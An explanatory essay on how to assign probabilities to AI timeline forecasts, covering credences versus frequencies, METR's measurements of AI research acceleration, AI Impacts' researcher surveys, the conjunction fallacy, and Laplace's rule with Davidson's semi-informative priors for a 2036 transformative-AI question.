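# Putting probabilities on competing futures for advanced AI when there are no data to fix them

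## What a probability means when nothing like the event has happened

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to remake science and the economy within a few years, others think the change will take much of the century, and a few doubt that it will come at all. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters usually state their views as probabilities, such as a 25% chance of AGI by one date and a 50% chance by another, and people cite those numbers when they argue about policy. But no past event closely resembles the arrival of such a technology, and nobody has measured several of the quantities needed to calculate such probabilities.

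### Frequencies and credences

If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%. Anyone can check this by drawing a ball, putting it back, repeating this a few hundred times and counting the white ones. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this urn with the statement that people have a 45% chance of landing on Mars before 2050. The years up to 2050 will happen only once, so nobody can check the 45% by counting repeated trials. While the 40% describes a frequency, the 45% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1.

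Credences also cover two different kinds of uncertainty. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because the toss is random, and studying the coin for longer will not help. Someone who has no idea which way a bent coin is biased would also give heads 50%, but out of ignorance, and a hundred practice tosses would change that number a lot. Alexander adds a third case, an unknown process that might be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election. Someone has sorted its outcomes into "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which, and the probability of heads is again 50%. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and leaves out how much anyone knows about them. Uncertainty about AI looks mostly like uncertainty about the bent coin, because there may well be a fact about how research responds to automation that people have not yet discovered.

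When the question is about a date, a forecaster's credence is spread over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A builder who gives a median of six weeks for a kitchen, with an 80% interval of four to fourteen, sees a one in ten chance of finishing before week four and a one in ten chance of still being there after week fourteen. Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also stretches further after the median than before it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 (his median) and 75% by 2045. Half of his credence therefore lies in the 18 years between 2027 and 2045, and an 80% interval would be wider.

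Some forecasters build a model instead of judging the date directly, and a model needs parameters, or input numbers. In a savings calculation, the interest rate is a parameter. A deposit takes about 23 years to double at 3% interest and about 12 years at 6%. In models of AI progress, one parameter is how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. The forecast date can be just as sensitive to that number, but forecasters can't look it up as they could an interest rate.

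### What people have measured

Trends in AI capability are the best-documented evidence about the future of AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long people needed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well at work that calls for judgement. METR had them design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,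 2026).

Companies have also begun to publish figures from their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data of this kind as evidence against the steeper benchmark curves. He finds that the length of task that agents complete reliably in real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those curves predict. So even the trends are open to dispute, though both sides can at least cite measurements.

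None of these curves covers the period when AI does most of the research that improves AI, which is when the fast and slow futures diverge. Decades of progress might fit into a few years if each improvement brings the next one sooner, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. But the curves could flatten if computing power runs short or good ideas get harder to find.

Until this autumn, outsiders had mainly the companies' own word on how strong this feedback is. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the gain. METR would not be surprised if the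 true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

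Forecasters therefore have a first, rough value for this parameter, from one company at one time. They don't know how the value changes as the models improve, and which future happens depends on that. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says that some unknown function turns AI talent and computing power into progress, and that nobody has seen how it behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. He thinks progress could fizzle out or "go vertical". METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it does not express confidence in the latest one.

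### Updating on thin evidence

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for how far a finding like METR's should move anyone. It starts from a prior, the probability a person holds before taking the new evidence into account, and in symbols it reads

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E),

where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. Suppose a reader gives 30% to the hypothesis that AI research has begun to feed on itself, each speed-up bringing on a larger one. She thinks METR would find a doubling with probability 80% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. The chance of a doubling is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and her new credence is 0.24 ÷ 0.52, about 46%. Her colleague has the same prior but thinks a doubling would turn up 70% of the time even without any such loop. He ends at 0.24 ÷ 0.73, about 33%.

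They agree on the rule but disagree about how often a company outside any such loop would show a doubling anyway, and nobody has a sample of companies from which to find out. In the urn example, counting the balls gives the corresponding quantities.

People reacted differently to the METR assessment partly because, as the rule implies, evidence changes a person's view little if they already expected it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports that the assessment moved many people towards earlier dates, but that he changed his own view only slightly because he had seen the acceleration coming. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

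### Three routes to a number

One person's credence gives nobody else a reason to share it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways.

The most familiar way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might shift by 20% or so depending on the data chosen, but insurers can tolerate that. Another way is to deduce the number from a theory that both parties trust. Narayanan and Kapoor take their example from Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the suspect is searching methodically for a jewel inside one of six busts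 of Napoleon, so the only uncertainty left is which bust holds it. The remaining way is judgement, where the forecaster gives a number without showing how they reached it and asks for trust, usually because of earlier successes.

With asteroids, unlike AI, past cases and theory support each other. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to wreck civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. Because the same physics governs small and large impacts, they can use the relation between energy and frequency to estimate how often very large ones should occur. From nuclear test data and some assumptions from physics, they can also estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. A sceptic can check the resulting probability, so the lack of a precedent cannot by itself be what makes it hard to put probabilities on AI futures.

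For AI, one could try the same thing by extending METR's curve from tasks of a week to tasks of a year. But forecasters have no theory showing that week-long and year-long tasks belong on one curve, or that the curve will hold once AI does the research. Some have tried to supply a theory by assuming that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and then estimating how much the brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far shakier than the ones behind the asteroid figures. They also think we can learn nothing from the usual past cases, such as the industrial revolution, about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Unlike an asteroid's orbit, the arrival of advanced AI also depends on what people decide to do. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and a forecast has to include a guess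 about whether anyone will.

That leaves forecasters to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The experts' high-end estimates were at least a hundred times the superforecasters' low-end estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on elections can show which group to believe.

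Their criticism is aimed at forecasts of extinction, though. They are less critical of forecasts of AI milestones, which they call more achievable and more meaningful as long as the outcome is unambiguous. Forecasts of AI's wider effects on science fall between the two. Making them doesn't require a view on whether humans will lose control, but it requires much more than predicting a benchmark score.

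### Whether a one-off event can have a probability

A more basic objection would make the quality of the evidence irrelevant. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a conversation in which Alice calls something 20% likely and Bob replies that she just made the number up. Bob's objection rests on frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. On a strict reading of this view, an event that can happen only once has no probability.

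Alexander's *In Continued Defense* starts from ordinary speech. No one objects when an engineer says that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". Trips to Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy by then are also very unlikely, and the Andromeda trip would need new physics. To show how the three differ in likelihood, the engineer can pile up adverbs or use percentages.

Alexander's stronger argument is based on how well good forecasters' numbers perform. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record, might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. About 17% of the things to which the team gives that number happen. Other skilled forecasters would arrive at a similar figure, it moves in the right direction with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who relied on some other number. Alexander suggests that anyone who still refuses to call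 it a probability can call it a "shmrobability", but should treat it in exactly the same way.

This answers the frequentist, because the frequency is now counted over the team's forecasts. The impeachment can happen at most once, but the team has answered hundreds of questions. The answer helps less with AI, since a record on impeachments is only weak evidence of skill on such a different question. Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics, but he still thinks a number expresses a lightly held opinion better than a phrase does.

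Alexander goes further and claims that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), by the hosts of the podcast Increments, who do not defend frequentism either, attacks that step. One difficulty is that the same ignorance gives different probabilities depending on how the options are listed. If the question is whether a technology arrives by 2036, an even split gives 50%. If the options are arrival by 2036, arrival later and no arrival ever, an even split gives 33%. Alexander's case survives this because he immediately adds that nobody is so ignorant. People know, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the probability then depends entirely on how a person balances the things they do know, and he offers no rule for doing that.

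The blogger theviolethour raises a different objection in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*. A poker player who knows the deck and the rules does well to work out the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who doesn't know what a card game is would do better to ask about the rules than to assign credences to whatever occurs to them. Bayes' rule assumes a complete list of possibilities, and with AI the list itself may be wrong. This seems the most serious of the philosophical objections, although it is more a reason to wait before assigning probabilities than to never assign them. People have to act before they know all the possibilities, and Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes that they should then do without probabilities and choose whichever idea best survives criticism. If several survive, he would have them keep criticising, which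 is hard to do when a decision is due by a deadline.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with Alexander about one-off events. Their objection is empirical. They think the existing forecasts of extinction from AI lack support, and they object in particular to using them in public policy. A company may act on a hunch, but when a government restricts the release of AI models, the people it disadvantages can fairly ask for its reasons, and a probability alone is not a reason. One reader replied beneath their essay that if the estimates are so poor, the two have little reason to be confident in their own claim that restrictions would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a principle about political justification, and someone who thinks that inaction also imposes risks on people who never agreed to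 them will place the burden elsewhere.

### The question of 2036

Forecasting methods can be compared only on the same question, and a useful one is how probable transformative AI is by the end of 2036. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress would. METR's twofold figure would not meet that definition even if it were exactly right, because it describes how fast one company improves its own models, not the progress of science and technology at large.

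Alexander's forecasts in *My AI Opinions* show how much a probability depends on how the event is worded. His credence in AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs reaches 50% in 2034 and 75% in 2045, so if it rises evenly between those years, it is about 55% in 2036. He gives only a 50% chance that, within ten years of that AI arriving, there will be AI that could make a century of technological progress in one year, given laboratories and factories. He gives no probability for a doubling of the rate of progress, which requires far less than a century of progress in a year but arguably more than AI that is merely able to do office work.

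## Defining the futures before giving them probabilities

Alexander's two forecasts are about different events, so they don't conflict. Anyone who wants a probability for 2036 has to choose one event and also decide what could happen instead.

### Four futures

Probabilities over a set of futures should add up to 100% only if no two of the futures can both happen and one of them must. Lists of AI futures often fail the first condition. For example, "AI begins to improve itself", "governments slow the research" and "the investment boom collapses" could all happen in the same decade. Someone could give them 50%, 40% and 30% without contradicting herself, but she would still not have a probability for any overall outcome in 2036, such as all three having happened by then.

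Splitting by date avoids the overlap, since transformative AI can arrive for the first time only once. The table divides the possibilities into four, with invented percentages that only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Transformative AI arrives | Credence now | Credence if it has not arrived by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2030 | 15% | 0% |
| in 2031–2036 | 25% | 29% |
| in 2037–2100 | 40% | 47% |
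| not by 2100 | 20% | 24% |

The forecaster's answer to the question about 2036 is the sum of the first two rows, 40%. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, she crosses out the first row and divides the others by 0.85 so that they add up to 100% again. Her credence in arrival in 2031–2036 rises from 25% to 29%, and her credence in arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 40% to 29%. This calculation leaves out the other things she would learn in those years. She also doesn't have to start with 25% in each row just because there are four rows.

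The last row covers several possibilities, such as the technology being impossible, people banning it, or a war ending the research. A forecaster who estimates the row by adding up such reasons also needs to include a probability for reasons nobody has thought of. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the final probability should include the chance that one's own assessment is wrong. They reply that the result is then bound to be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. That seems right, but leaving out the unknown reasons is also a guess, because it sets their probability to zero. Not all surprises belong in the last row, since an unforeseen discovery could just as well bring transformative AI forward.

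### Every task and every job

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the results show how much a predicted date can depend on how the event is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to around 20,000 people, paid those who took part and heard back from 15%.

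One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence". Another was when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, or "full automation of labor". For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

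Survey respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will beat people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2116. The other surveys have the same gap. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job as well.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
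|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

People usually call these years medians, but they are not the median respondent's answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

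AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Both dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The survey also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic and much of the other evidence on how far AI speeds up research.

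Grace and her co-authors don't know why the answers about tasks and jobs differ so much. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs came last, after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may still have had that hardest case in mind when they answered. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire also asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years, and some respondents may have taken this to mean that employers would actually replace everyone.

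It is an easy mistake to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that the labour figure requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the definition rules out. (Language models drafted most of their text, for the research organisation RAND, and researchers checked and revised it.)

Answers to another of the survey's questions give the earlier date some support. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years to go, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for jobs. The calculation is crude and ignores any acceleration. Still, anyone who quotes only the date for tasks is quoting the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. In *What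 do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts called its own headline figure biased because it left out the labour answers.

The difference is large for 2036. The 2023 curve for tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2036. The curve for jobs does not reach 10% until 2037. The 28% also depends on the assumption that nothing disrupts science. Someone who gives 50% on that assumption, and sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would delay the machines past the date, should give 45% without it. The four futures in the first table do not depend on this assumption.

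Transformative AI is different from both of these events. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. On that view, transformative AI could come decades after high-level machine intelligence. It could also come first, because doubling the pace of research might not require machines that are better than people at physical work such as plumbing.

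### The same definition in different words

Grace and her colleagues also varied the form of the question while keeping the definition fixed. They gave a random half of the respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. They gave the other half dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Sarma and colleagues put effects of this kind at ten to fifteen years, a little less than the gap here. Since only the form of the question differed, the gap gives some idea of how loosely researchers hold these dates.

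Another weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, is that people who reply may differ from those who don't. This probably affects the dates less than the wording does. AI Impacts found that researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to take part and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fuller sample might have given a somewhat earlier year. AI Impacts advises readers to treat all the answers as rough estimates.

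Comparisons between surveys are harder still, because both the definition and the respondents change. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines "human-level machine intelligence" as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median of 2030 among participants in the project's forecasting survey. That is twelve years earlier than AI Impacts' latest figure. But this definition, unlike AI Impacts', leaves out physical work, and people who fill in a forecasting survey out of interest may differ from a cross-section of published researchers. Nobody can tell how much of the twelve-year gap comes from each difference.

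Under a looser definition, the event may already have happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists. The poll is small, but those respondents would have to put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 100%, which would not show what they expect to happen to science.

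People would still disagree even if they agreed on definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Shared definitions would at least make it clear how much of the disagreement is about AI rather than about what the terms mean.

### A question that can be settled or a question that matters

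Forecasters can get a shared definition by making it so precise that nobody could argue about the outcome. Suppose a forecasting site asks whether machines will reach "parity" with humans by 2040 and uses a set of university exams as the test. Anyone could check the result, and a probability above 90% might be reasonable. But a reader who sees "parity" beside that number will probably imagine much more than good exam marks.

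It is hard to tell when AI has sped up scientific and technological progress enough to count as transformative, because economists and historians have no agreed measure of the rate of progress. AI might double the number of papers without doubling what people learn from them, or it might transform drug discovery and leave construction as it was. People could argue for years about whether AI had crossed the threshold, as they now argue about AGI. Some forecasters use a broader threshold that also includes mass unemployment or AI that could seize power, but these could happen years apart.

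The argument for accepting a vague threshold is that people use forecasts to plan. They need to know how long they have to make AI safe, pass laws or finish a training course before the world changes so much that their plans no longer fit it. A precise substitute doesn't tell them that. For example, the date when AI could do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely may depend on the last few jobs, which might stay with humans because the law requires a person to take responsibility. Forecasters would then spend their effort on a detail that makes little difference to anyone's plans, and would still need a second forecast to connect the milestone with the change people care about.

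That second forecast can contain most of the uncertainty. Let M be the exam milestone and T transformative AI, both by the end of 2036. Then

P(T) = P(T given M) × P(M) + P(T given not M) × P(not M).

If machines have a 95% chance of passing the exams, and the chance of transformative AI is 30% if they pass and 10% if they don't, the overall probability of transformative AI is 0.285 + 0.005, or 29%. Raising the 30% to 60% raises the total to 57.5%. Nobody can check the 30% against exam results, so asking a precise question about exams has only moved the vagueness into that estimate.

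The vagueness matters when the disputed dates fall in different rows. A dispute over whether the threshold was crossed in 2060 or 2063 makes no difference to the four futures, because both years are in the same row, but a similar dispute around the end of 2036 can matter. If a forecaster gives each year near that date a probability of 4%, and thinks people could reasonably disagree by three years about when the threshold was crossed, this vagueness alone makes the forecast uncertain by about 12 percentage points. That is tolerable when comparing forecasts that range from below 10% to above 50%, but it makes a difference between 35% and 40% meaningless.

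### Detailed stories

A forecaster can also define a future by telling a story. For example, in 2028 a company hands its research over to AI, a rival steals the model, the two race each other, and by the end of 2030 science moves twice as fast as before. If this story comes true, transformative AI will have arrived by the end of 2030. But it could also arrive by then without a theft, in another country, or through a slower build-up in many laboratories. Adding a detail B to a future A cannot make it more probable, because P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

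The story can still feel more likely than the bare date, because it gives a cause for each step and so shows the reader one way the change could come about. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment in the early 1980s, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability.

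People make the opposite mistake when they treat an objection to one story as an objection to the whole row. A critic who shows that the theft is implausible has removed one route to transformative AI by 2030, and perhaps a very narrow one. The probability of the whole row should fall only if the same objection applies to many other routes. AI 2027, the best-known scenario of this type, was an illustration that many readers took as a prediction, so a quiet 2027 would count heavily against its story but less against early dates in general.

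Some surveys present stories of this kind to experts as if they were complete options. According to *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert gives a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days and weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A "slow" scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative, gets 28%. A commenter beneath the announcement thinks it misreports the experts' answers. Even if the figures are reported correctly, a world in which AI speeds up research enormously but writes mediocre novels does not match the "rapid" description, though it would certainly belong in the first row of the table. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2030, even though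 the date is the same.

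## Getting a starting probability from past attempts and comparable cases

The percentages in the table of four futures were invented. A real forecaster needs a basis for hers, starting with a prior that she can update on evidence about AI.

One old answer is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its weakness is that the result depends on how many possibilities are listed. In the earlier dispute over Alexander's 50%, the probability for 2036 falls to 33% when the list has three options instead of two.

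Giving equal weight to each calendar year is also arbitrary, because the result depends on where the list ends. If the list runs from 2027 to 2100, the ten years through 2036 get 10/74, or 13.5%. But nothing about AI singles out 2100 as the place to stop, and if the list runs to 2200, the same ten years get less than 6%. Here too, the result depends on how "never" is treated. Adding it as one more equally weighted entry on the list up to 2100 hardly changes the result (10/75, or 13.3%), but giving "never" a 50% chance and spreading the other half equally over the years lowers it to 6.8%.

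The principle of indifference works for dice because a die has six faces of the same shape, so there is a physical reason to count six options. There is no such reason to divide the possibilities for transformative AI into a particular number of options. The principle also leaves out the fact, accepted by almost everyone, that people have been trying to build AGI for seventy years without success.

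### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to use a record like that. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Past frequency alone would give a probability of 100%, which is far too confident after three sunrises. It would also give AGI a probability of zero, because AGI has never been achieved.

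Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He still relied on indifference, but he applied it to the unknown chance p and then updated his estimate using the record of successes and failures.

Each year of AGI research can be treated as a trial with an unknown probability of success, p. To find the chance of success next year after n failures, we can picture p as a random point on a ruler that runs from 0 to 1. Each year adds another random point and counts as a success if that point lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p. After n failures, p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Next year succeeds only if its point lands to the left of them all. Since every point is placed at random in the same way, the new point has one chance in n + 2 of being the leftmost.

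So after n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, the mark is still the leftmost point after m more trials with probability (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), and the chance of at least one success in those trials is

m ÷ (n + 1 + m).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies this rule to AGI before explaining what is wrong with it. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. His definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work. He starts counting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people regard as the start of AI research. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI arrives in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

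Under Laplace's rule, when n is zero, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving within a year and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within ten years. These probabilities are much too high, because people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The rule leaves that knowledge out and lowers the probability only as failures accumulate, so its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

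The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. The difference nearly disappears after a long record (monthly trials still give 192/961, or 20%, for 2036), but the early gap is another sign that something is wrong with the starting assumption.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson uses Laplace's formula with different inputs. He imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and receives one note a year on how much effort people have put into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He calls a reasonable forecast by this person a semi-informative prior because it uses a little information: the effort, the failure so far, and general knowledge of how long comparable projects take.

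The most important choice is the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2, while Davidson's central value is 1/300. Using that value and his other choices, a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299.

The forecaster also has to decide how quickly failure should change her mind. Laplace's 1/2 is what she would believe if she had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. To start at 1/300, she can imagine one success and 299 failures, then add the real failures as they come in. Or she can imagine half a success and 149.5 failures. That also gives 1/300, but because there are fewer imagined trials, each real failure lowers her estimate more. Davidson calls the imagined successes "virtual successes". To choose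 their number, he considers someone who starts at 1/100 and then sees a century of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, her estimate for the next year drops to 1/1100, which seems an overreaction to a result that was not very surprising. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which seems too small a change. With one, it falls to 1/200, which he finds the most reasonable.

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within m more trials after n failures is

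m ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m).

The term 1/f − 1 is the number of imagined failures. If f is 1/2, there is one imagined failure and the formula is Laplace's. If f is 1/300, the probability of success in the next 16 years, after 64 years of failure, is 16/379, or about 4%. Using half an imagined success instead of one, with the same f, would lower that to 3.6%.

The start date affects the estimate less than one might expect. Counting from 2000, when people could first afford about as much computing power as a brain has, gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives about 3% when Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years. Without weighting, the chance is only 0.22%, because a year in the ancient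 world counts as much as a year today, despite containing less technological progress.

He uses an example about rain to explain why the record of failure has so little effect. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees ten dry days. If she first put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, she now puts it at 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she is now at 1/60. The second estimate barely moves because she already expected little rain. Seventy years without AGI likewise barely change the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries.

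The formula implausibly makes AGI more likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, so the probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones. The estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Correcting the flaw raises the estimate, so the flaw is no reason to think 4.2% is too high.

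### Why the estimate falls while AI improves

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without success and 10 will remain. Laplace's rule then gives 10/81, or about 12%, and f = 1/300 gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. Both estimates have fallen by more than a third since 2020.

Only the numerators have shrunk, because n + m is always the 80 years between 1956 and 2036. Each year that ends without AGI lowers the Laplace estimate by 1.2 percentage points and the other by about a quarter of a point, whatever else happened in AI that year. Since 2020, AI systems have gone from doing short exercises to doing tasks that take a person a working week. The isolated forecaster doesn't know this. She has learned only that less time is left, so she is right to lower her estimate.

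Davidson left out such evidence on purpose, and he acknowledges this as a weakness because some people consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Many people today would say the omission makes them too low.

A forecaster who does know about the progress can add it afterwards with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. She divides the probability that AGI arrives by 2036 by the probability that it doesn't, then multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. Suppose she thinks progress like that of the past six years is ten times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036. Then a prior of 2.6% becomes 21%, and a prior of 12% becomes 58%. The factor of ten is invented, but with any factor of that size the choice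 of prior makes a large difference to the answer.

### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort in a field that has been growing fast. Davidson therefore considers two other kinds of trial, a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Using percentages gives every doubling of effort the same weight, which suits a forecaster who doesn't know even to within a factor of a hundred how much effort AGI will take.

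When he counts trials by growth in the number of researchers, he uses an ordinary field as the baseline. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he chooses f so that AI research growing at 4.3% would give the same results as calendar years. Judging by the number of published papers, he estimates that AI research actually grows at about 11% a year. At that rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 years count as roughly 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years.

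Computing power had grown even faster. Its price fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. In 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. For 2036 he took $100 million as a cautious guess and $100 billion as a bold one. To compare computing power with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. This gives a probability of 7% with the cautious spending and 13% with the bold spending.

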